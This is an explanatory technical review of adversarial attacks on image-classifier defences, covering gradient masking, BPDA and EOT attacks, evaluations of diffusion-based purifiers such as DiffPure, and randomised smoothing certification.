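A defence can stop a gradient attack without making the classifier more robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give a minimal example, an undefended network whose class scores are rounded very finely. The rounding almost never changes which class scores highest, so nearly every adversarial image still works. But a tiny change to a pixel leaves the rounded scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it while searching for adversarial images.

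Making gradients uninformative is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three forms that result from a defence's design. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, stochastic gradients vary randomly between runs, and vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, shatters the gradient by replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit.

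Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) circumvents a step that makes gradients uninformative. Let g be the step and f the rest of the classifier's loss computation, so the loss on an image x is f(g(x)).

1. Choose a smooth function h that stays close to g. If g changes the image only slightly, h(x) = x will do.
2. Run the image forward through the real defence, including g, and compute the loss.
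3. Work backwards to the pixels as usual, but use the derivative of h where the derivative of g should go.
4. Take a PGD step with the result, project, and repeat.
5. Test the final image on the unmodified defence.

When g treats each pixel value separately, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ h′(x) · ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

When h(x) = x, the factor h′(x) is 1, so the attacker uses the gradient at the processed image. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps. Using h on the forward pass as well works much worse, and it did not work at all against one of the 2018 defences.

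Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 20 before classifying the image. An invented image has two grey pixels, 107 and 196, which round to 100 and 200. The budget is 8 and the step size is 4. If u₁ and u₂ are the rounded pixels, let the wrong class lead the correct one by

m = 2(u₁ − 100) − (u₂ − 200) − 50.

The gradient of m with respect to the rounded pixels is (2, −1). The rounding step is flat except at its jumps, so the true gradient with respect to the original pixels is zero.

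| Stage | Pixels | After rounding | True gradient | BPDA gradient | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 107, 196 | 100, 200 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | −50 |
| After step 1 | 111, 192 | 120, 200 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | −10 |
| After step 2 | 115, 188 | 120, 180 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | +10 |

Ordinary PGD would leave the pixels at 107 and 196. BPDA changes each pixel by 8, the rounding turns each change into one of 20, and the classifier mislabels the image.

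Rounding does protect some pixels. A value of 100 can rise only to 108, which still rounds to 100. But if the values are spread evenly, 40% of them are close enough to a jump to cross it in the direction the attacker wants, and each of those moves by 20. The average movement is 0.4 × 20 = 8, the same as without rounding. Against a linear classifier with thousands of inputs, the defence therefore achieves almost nothing except to remove the gradient. (MNIST is different, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, far from any jump.)

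*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found this failure in SABRE, a defence that processes an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. One release of SABRE's code rounded the input to eight levels and appeared to be 90% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. When Carlini switched the rounding off while searching for perturbations and back on for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%. In the original release, the processing step already had a useful gradient, but the developers' test used BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a worse one. Removing BPDA also reduced accuracy to 0%.

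Masking can also arise unintentionally. Developers often round a network's internal numbers to save memory, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the resulting zero gradients can be mistaken for robustness. An attacker can compute adversarial inputs on a full-precision copy and use them against the rounded network.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Another of the 2018 defences resizes each image at random and places it at a random position on a blank background. The original image is 299 pixels wide, the resized one is between 299 and 330, and the background is 331. Together, the sizes and positions give 12,528 possible versions of each image. A perturbation that works on one version may fail on another, so a gradient from a single run is unreliable for the attacker.

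Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average instead. If t is a random transformation and L is the loss, the attacker maximises the expected loss, whose gradient is

∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y).

At each step, the attacker draws n new transformations, computes a gradient through each one, averages the gradients and takes an ordinary PGD step.

A few runs of a randomised defence can be enough to find the sign of the average gradient. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +3 in 60% of runs and −2 in the other 40%, so its average is +1. A single run gives the wrong sign 40% of the time, while the average of ten runs has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time and is zero another 11% of the time.

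The developers of the resizing defence had attacked it using a small, fixed set of transformations, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more transformations as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier in all ten runs. The attacker only needs to sample enough of the 12,528 possible versions to find a direction that works on most of them.

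BPDA and EOT also work together. *Obfuscated Gradients* used both against a defence that randomly deletes pixels and then fills them in with a procedure that has no usable gradient.

### Vanishing gradients and a change of variable

Defense-GAN, a 2018 defence tested on MNIST, uses a generator that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. When an image arrives, the defence searches for the z whose picture is closest to that image, then classifies the picture instead. The generator is meant to produce only normal digits, so the perturbation should disappear.

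The search runs many steps of gradient descent, and an attacker who differentiates through it must multiply together the derivatives of all the steps. Over 200 steps, scaling the gradient by 0.9 each time would shrink it to about 10⁻⁹ of its original size, while scaling it by 1.1 would enlarge it nearly 200 million times. Defences that clean images with diffusion models also run many steps in sequence.

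The attacker can avoid the search by looking only at images that it should leave alone. Write the image as x = h(z), where h is smooth and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z then passes through h once and never through the search. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the attacker minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where x is the original image, ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong, and c balances the two aims. This found adversarial images that the generator could produce exactly, with an average L2 distortion only 1.46 times what an undefended classifier required. Restricting images to the generator's output is therefore not a sound basis for a defence.

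Defense-GAN's search should return some adversarial images unchanged, but these images did not defeat the defence in practice because the search is imperfect and often moves away from them. A separate BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of images. The defence kept 55% accuracy, partly because its search does not work as designed.

### The nine defences of 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients* examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The attacks stayed within the threat model chosen by each defence's developers and ran for 100 to 10,000 steps, as needed. On ImageNet, they aimed for randomly chosen labels, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The table gives each defence's accuracy without added adversarial training, except for the two defences that are themselves forms of adversarial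 training.

| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector based on distances between neighbouring images | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
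| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with images from an earlier model | None found | CIFAR-10, at half the budget | 15% |

The study counts six of the seven masking defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Including the detector is slightly unfair, because its developers proposed it as a way to study adversarial images rather than as a defence. The attack also needed no special technique to break it. It ignored the detector and made the classifier very confident in the wrong label.

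Both defences that withstood the attacks were forms of adversarial training. Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could make a classifier less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy in its developers' tests but 30% under BPDA, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the classifier on images from an attack that the encoding weakened, so the classifier did not learn to resist a stronger one.

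In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied a defence that trains one classifier on each of 72 transformations and pools their predictions. When the transformations were reversible, such as shifts and rotations, PGD images made against a single member lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. Ensembles using irreversible transformations, such as compression and added noise, kept about 50% accuracy. Liao and colleagues credit the difference to the irreversible transformations, but they attacked those ensembles only with images transferred from other models. A BPDA attack might have removed much of the difference.

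### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the number of values in the layer. They knew about the 2018 attacks and believed this design would resist them.

Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and k is 2, so the layer keeps only the first two values. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, it replaces the second. If the next layer gives the second value a weight of +4 and the third a weight of −4, their contribution jumps from +2 to −2.04. Such jumps cause more jumps in later layers, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the network's behaviour on images very close to it. Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA would fail because they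 knew of no smooth substitute, and because any substitute's errors would build up from layer to layer.

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" reported that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50.7% accuracy under attack with k-Winners-Take-All and 43.6% with the usual activation function. Without adversarial training, the figures were 13.1% and 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope directly instead of looking for a smooth substitute. For each step of the attack, they added random noise to the image 20,000 times and averaged the resulting gradients. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

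Xiao and colleagues tested for gradient masking with adversarial images made on other networks, and took their low success rate as a good sign. Tramèr and colleagues reply that such attacks work well only when the two networks are very similar, and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so their failure is weak evidence of robustness.

RobustBench lists a different k-Winners-Take-All network, the one with 79.28% clean accuracy on which FAB had no effect. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and one more run of cross-entropy APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it further to 7.40%. Even AutoAttack can therefore overestimate the robustness of a model with masked gradients when each of its attacks runs only once.

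Four other defences on the same list did worse without any special attack. *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* scores 1.35%, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* 0.28%, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* 0.26% and *ClusTR* 0.00%. An undefended network scores 0.0%. The four defences therefore have almost no robustness, but these scores alone do not prove that they mask gradients, since a poorly run attack can also make a defence look good.

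### Reinforcement learning as a defence

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) proposed training the classifier by trial and error. For each training image, the method picks a label, half the time at random and otherwise according to the classifier's own probabilities, and makes that label more probable only if it is correct. The resulting network is deterministic when in use, but its gradients are small and keep changing direction during an attack. The similarity between successive PGD gradients (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite) was about 0.8 for an ordinary network and −0.2 for this one.

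The paper's main claim is that the defence raises accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 56%, while clean accuracy falls by two percentage points. The paper's other tests point to a different conclusion.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, with adversarial training | Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
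| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| Images made on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| AutoAttack, ending with Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

The L-infinity results refute the 56% robust accuracy reported at an L2 budget of 7.0. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of 3.48, so every image permitted under an L-infinity budget of 16/255 is also permitted under the L2 budget. PGD found misclassified images within the L-infinity budget for all but 4.18% of the test set. The network's robust accuracy at the L2 budget is therefore at most 4.18%, and the other 52 percentage points come from images for which the L2 search missed an adversarial example that exists. By the same argument, the version with adversarial training has a robust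 accuracy of at most 8.49%, compared with the reported 48.63%.

Reinforcement learning alone also failed the other tests. It gained 0.36 points under AutoAttack, and adversarial images made on an ordinary network fooled it almost as often as they fooled that network. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), it scored slightly below ordinary training under AutoAttack. Zou and colleagues accept most of this, and write that their method makes adversarial images harder to find but does not remove them. They also prove a limit on how far PGD can raise the loss, but the limit applies only to the path PGD takes, and another attack can take a different path.

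The combination with adversarial training looks better. Its lead over the paper's own baseline on CIFAR-10 holds under AutoAttack, including Square Attack, and under transferred images, which is evidence that it resists these attacks better. But the baseline was weak, because it was trained on one-step FGSM images with a budget of only 3/255. The reinforcement learning runs also made 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary training, so longer training on attacked images may account for some of the lead. On the harder datasets, the lead under AutoAttack shrinks to about one point, while clean accuracy is 7 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 12 points lower on ImageNet-100.

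The defence has not passed an adaptive test. Zou and colleagues call AutoAttack adaptive, but Carlini objected when the SABRE paper used the term that way, because an attack is adaptive only if someone designed it for the defence in question. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All is the obvious one to try, since it averages gradients over random noise and so directly addresses gradients that keep changing direction. Zou and colleagues do not report trying it, and they list attacks designed for their networks as future work.

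### When a higher cost protects

Zou and colleagues argue that their method still "raises the bar", because an attacker can no longer rely on standard PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients* rejects this kind of argument, saying that a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial image takes ten seconds instead of one. The survey *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says designers should avoid masking.

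That claim is right about the classifier but too strong about security, because locks and passwords also work by making attacks take more effort. The extra effort protects when it outweighs what the attacker stands to gain and there is no easier way in. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All used two million gradients per image, which would hardly deter someone who needs to alter one valuable image but might stop someone who needs to alter a million worthless ones.

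The number of queries an attack needs matters most when the attacker can only query the model through the defender's service, which can charge for queries, limit them or detect an unusual number. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (2025) reports that Square Attack needed an average of 2,847 queries and succeeded 24.3% of the time against its malware detector. A service could block a customer long before that many queries.

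Masking usually fails the other condition, because an attacker can get round it with less computation. An attacker facing the reinforcement learning network can train an ordinary network on the same data, which takes about 20 minutes on one Nvidia A100, and reuse it for every image. The defender's training takes about 300 minutes, so the defence takes fifteen times as much computation as getting round it.

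Breaking these defences also takes expert labour, since somebody has to work out why the gradients fail. The amount of labour needed may fall. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without help. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Those results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

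## Cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification uses a second model to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches the classifier. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, two of the nine defences attacked in 2018, worked this way. Researchers returned to the idea when diffusion models began to produce much better images than earlier generators. Purification is attractive in practice because the classifier does not need retraining, and a purifier trained only on ordinary images does not depend on predicting the attack.

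### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which most later purifiers modify or use as a baseline. It needs a diffusion model already trained on ordinary images. Such a model defines a gradual path from an image to pure noise, usually in 1,000 steps, and learns to follow the path backwards by predicting the noise in a noisy image. DiffPure goes only part of the way along the path:

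1. Take the submitted image x, which may contain a perturbation.
2. Choose a stopping time t*. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues chose 0.1, which is step 100 of 1,000.
3. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random noise ε, all in one calculation: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases.
4. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
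5. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

With the usual settings, α is about 0.90 at step 100. The third stage therefore multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0 to 255 scale. The perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 8 on the same scale.

### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones. But the noise also hides the picture, so the diffusion model has to generate more of the output itself. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Increasing the noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. With still more noise, robust accuracy falls too, because too little of the object remains.

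The noise hides the perturbation less than comparing 41 with 8 suggests, because it changes each pixel value independently, while the perturbation changes them all in a coordinated pattern. If the attacker changes every value by the maximum allowed, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.74 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. After 100 noising steps, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.16 along the perturbation's direction, so the pattern still stands out by about ten standard deviations. After 300 steps, it stands out by nearly three. The noise weakens the pattern without erasing it, so the defence depends heavily on how the reverse process treats what remains.

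The reverse process does not restore the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the L2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that purifiers tend to smooth perturbations into a consistent direction and seldom reverse them.

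Liu and Wei offer a better explanation of why purification helps. When they held the random noise fixed and purified many slightly altered copies of one image, the radius of the group of copies shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. An attacker who can move the purified image only about a quarter as far is less likely to push it across a decision boundary. More noising steps compress the group further, and accuracy under an attack with fixed noise rose from 8.6% at 50 steps to 23.7% at 100 and 35.3% at 150.

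When the noise varied from run to run, the radius grew to 3.28. So the random noise affects the purified image far more than the attacker's perturbation does, which makes the defence hard to attack and to test.

### Getting a gradient through a hundred random steps

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the submitted image. Computing it means working back through the classifier and then through about 100 successive steps of the diffusion network. The standard method stores the intermediate values from every layer at every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps and soon exceeds what a graphics processor has. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists two further obstacles: the randomness of the cleaning process, and gradients that vanish or explode over so many steps.

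BPDA avoids the problem by treating the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. This approximation is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that it is poor for diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even clean images. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA combined with EOT.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction instead of storing intermediate values. This keeps memory use constant. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

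*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through this process, which is short enough to fit in memory, then tests the resulting image on the full defence. The gradient is only approximate, but the attack was much stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

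Li and colleagues computed the exact gradient by gradient checkpointing, which trades time for memory:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving only the image after each step and the random noise that the step used.
2. Go to the last step and recompute it from its saved input, this time keeping the intermediate values.
3. Use those values to carry the gradient back across the step, then discard them. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ.
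4. Repeat for each earlier step until the gradient reaches the submitted image.

Only one step's intermediate values are in memory at any time. Reusing the saved noise is essential because fresh noise would give the gradient of a different run.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses the same technique and moves the saved images out of the graphics processor's memory. Memory use then stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, but the calculation takes about twice as long. On a different purifier, which takes 1,500 steps, the standard calculation ran out of memory after 150. MEFA's gradients are no more exact than those of Li and colleagues. Its larger contribution is a more careful way of scoring a defence whose answer for the same image varies between runs.

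These attacks need a lot of computation. An attack with 200 PGD steps, 20 runs averaged at each step and 100 denoising steps in each run uses the diffusion network 400,000 times per image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) reports that a similar attack on 1,024 ImageNet-sized images took about seven days on eight Nvidia RTX 4090 cards.

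### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with one run of the defence for each final image.

| Test | Gradient | Attack | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 runs averaged | 512 | 70.64% |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs averaged | 1,024 | 55.96% |
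| Liu and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs averaged | 1,024 | 48.93% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs averaged | 512 | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs averaged | 512 | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs averaged | 510 | 43.53% |

The last four results are too close to tell apart, because a sample of about 500 images has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points and the tests did not all use the same images or classifier. More computation of the same kind doesn't seem to help the attacker. Accuracy was 45.64% when Li and colleagues doubled the number of averaged runs, and 46.16% when they doubled the number of PGD steps.

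AutoAttack, the standard test for other defences, is a weak test of defences that clean the image first. Lee and Kim measured 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under plain PGD with EOT. Liu and colleagues found a bug in the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. With the bug fixed, that version gave results similar to PGD's but needed much more computation.

In the original paper, Nie and colleagues also tested a reverse process that adds no fresh noise. Its robust accuracy was 39.86%, about 31 points lower than DiffPure's, which they took as a sign that randomness strengthens the defence. Under the exact-gradient attack of Li and colleagues, the random version scored 45.83% and a version without fresh noise scored 41.21%. Most of the 31-point gap was therefore probably due to the first attack handling randomness poorly.

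The long chain of denoising steps adds little robustness by itself. Without fresh noise, Li and colleagues could cut the reverse process from 100 steps to one with almost no change in robust accuracy (41.41%). This saves both defenders and attackers most of the computation.

DiffPure has a robust accuracy of about 46%, far below the roughly 75% that the best adversarially trained classifiers reach with the same perturbation budget. On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% with one classifier and 44.39% with another. Du and colleagues reduced these figures to 22% and 34%, though they tested only 100 images.

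### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu and colleagues went further and gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use on the attacked image, so the attacker knew the noise in advance but could not choose it. They ran this test on a smaller diffusion model than DiffPure's, at the same budget of 8/255.

| What the attacker knows besides the weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
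| Nothing more | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during the reverse steps | 35.25% |
| All the noise | 16.80% |

Liu and Wei ran a similar experiment and found 59.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knew all the noise.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) had concluded nearly the opposite, that most of DiffPure's robustness came from the denoising. It fixed the noise and still measured 67% robust accuracy, compared with 88% for the random version. But 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so the attack was evidently too weak to show how robust either version is.

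Liu and colleagues argue that it is fair to count a purifier's noise as part of white-box knowledge, because the purifier's output depends on both the image and the noise. An attacker who knows only the weights therefore does not know the whole function. However, the usual convention, which Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, allows the defender to keep fresh noise secret.

The usual convention, that the attacker does not know the noise in advance, seems right for a defence that draws unpredictable noise for each submission. Knowing future random numbers is more like having a stolen password than a copy of the model. The stricter assumption, that the attacker does know the noise, is fair when the noise is predictable. This can happen when the program starts from a fixed seed, which researchers often set to make their experiments repeatable. Defenders can easily avoid the problem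 by using a secure random number generator. Anyone who quotes the 46% figure should say where the noise comes from.

The test is a good diagnostic even where it is unfair as a threat model. It separates the protection due to purification from the protection due to unpredictability, and shows that unpredictability provides more. Liu and Wei call the protection from unpredictability gradient masking, because the perturbations that EOT finds have a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbations for a known set of noise.

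The term "masking" goes a little too far, because it implies that a damaging image exists. An image that defeats one draw of the noise may be harmless under the next, and there may be no image that defeats most draws. When Liu and colleagues tried to attack 128 known sets of noise at once, the loss rose much less than when they attacked a single set. This result and the failure of extra averaging in Li and colleagues' tests both suggest that such an image may not exist, but neither proves that a better attack is impossible.

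### Submitting the same image again

An attacker who cannot predict the noise can submit the attacked image again. If a defence classifies that image correctly with probability p on each independent run, it is right on all k runs with probability pᵏ. A defence that is right 90% of the time is right on all 20 submissions with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of submitting each image ten times. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, the classifier with DiffPure was right in 89.99% of runs, but it was right all ten times on only 73.69% of images. About a quarter of the images were therefore misclassified at least once in ten tries without any perturbation.

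DiffHammer is an attack designed for diffusion purifiers that looks for runs in which the purifier is vulnerable. Under this attack, the classifier with DiffPure was right in 40.64% of runs, and right all ten times on 17.70% of images. If every image had the same 40.64% chance on each run, only about 0.01% would be classified correctly all ten times. The real figure is much higher because some images are classified correctly nearly every time and others almost never, which an average over runs doesn't show.

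Whether retries belong in the threat model depends on the system. An attacker who uploads an image to a website can usually upload it again. The website could store its answer to each image and repeat it, but the attacker can avoid this by changing one pixel value by a single step.

The defender can also run the purifier many times and combine the outputs, so that repeated submissions of an image nearly always get the same answer. Du and colleagues evaluate defences this way, with 50 runs per image. For DiffPure, combining the runs raised clean accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33% and lowered robust accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76%. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, it raised robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%.

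Combining runs can raise or lower accuracy because it reinforces whichever answer is most common. Suppose the defence takes a majority vote of 51 runs between two labels. An image that single runs get right 60% of the time is then classified correctly about 93% of the time, but one that they get right 40% of the time is classified correctly only about 7% of the time. The vote also takes about 50 times as much computation per image as a single run.

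The scoring rule can also make an attack look stronger than it is. An attack that stops at the first run in which the classifier makes a mistake gets credit for a lucky draw of the noise. *DiffAttack* reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues reran the attack and checked its images over 50 runs, accuracy was 61.57%. Anyone reporting a randomised defence's robust accuracy therefore needs to state how many submissions the attacker gets and how they combined the classifier's answers.

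### Purifiers since DiffPure

DiffPure's diffusion model is not trained on attacked images, but several newer methods are. ADBM, proposed by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to turn a noisy attacked image back into the clean original. In their own test, with five denoising steps, ADBM reached 47.7% robust accuracy, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tune on attacked images, but first reshape each perturbation to look like Gaussian noise. They replace its values with random draws from a normal distribution, keeping the same rank order. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under their stronger attack. On ImageNet it rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%. They reached their highest figure, 69.63%, with a newer diffusion model and a larger classifier, but under the 20-step attack that had overstated plain DiffPure's robustness by seven points.

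FlowPure replaces the diffusion model with a flow, a network that learns which way to move an image at each point along a path. In one version, the path is a straight line from an attacked image x₀ to its clean original x₁, and the network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ at each intermediate image (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. At test time, this version starts from the submitted image and follows the predicted directions without randomness. A second version is more like DiffPure. It adds noise to the image, then follows a flow that leads from noise to ordinary images, injecting fresh noise along the way.

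Collaert and colleagues used DiffHammer to test both versions and several older purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images, submitting each image ten times. GDMP, in the table below, is a variant of DiffPure that keeps the purified image close to the submitted one.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy, average run | Accuracy under attack, average run | Right in all ten runs under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure with added noise | 89.60% | 43.12% | 21.87% |
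| DiffPure | 89.99% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
| GDMP | 92.41% | 33.78% | 14.90% |
| ADBM | 91.93% | 32.35% | 13.15% |
| FlowPure without noise, trained on PGD images | 96.00% | 1.17% | 1.17% |

ADBM did worse than DiffPure here, whereas ADBM's own paper found the opposite. The two tests used different attacks and classifiers, so they don't settle which purifier is better. They suggest, though, that a lead of a few points under one attack is weak evidence of a better purifier.

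The same caution applies to FlowPure's 2.5-point lead over DiffPure, which shrinks to 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 (16.06% against 15.87%). DiffHammer also takes its gradients from a shortened surrogate process, so an attack using exact gradients through the full purifier might lower all these figures.

Attacks that are not limited to small-norm perturbations can do more damage. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, reports that an attack using smooth, low-frequency changes reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy. TARO was substantially more robust to the same attack.

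A purifier's protection can depend heavily on the attacker not knowing about it, as with the version of FlowPure without noise. This version restored accuracy to 92.23% when PGD attacked only the classifier, without lowering clean accuracy, but accuracy fell to 1.17% when the attack included the purifier. Collaert and colleagues accept that adversarial training works better against attackers with full gradient access, and want researchers to pay more attention to attackers who are unaware of the purifier. Such attackers may well be common, but the protection is lost once they learn about the purifier.

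## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 71% to 44% as researchers attacked it more skilfully, although the defence had not changed. A certified defence avoids this problem because its proof that an image keeps its label covers every change within the budget, including those found by future attacks.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows only that a label is stable. A classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate for the wrong label, so certified accuracy counts only images that are also labelled correctly. They also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may resist every attack without anyone being able to prove it, while a linear classifier has an exact formula for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, even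 when that perturbation is tiny.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. If f gives class A with probability p under this noise, and p is above 1/2, then g returns A for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

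R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that f could be. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shift does most damage if f is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to δ. In that case the probability of A falls to

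Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.50, where A can lose its majority. For any other f with the same p, the probability of A is at least as high after a shift of the same size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

Since nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, they estimate it:

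1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, report the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

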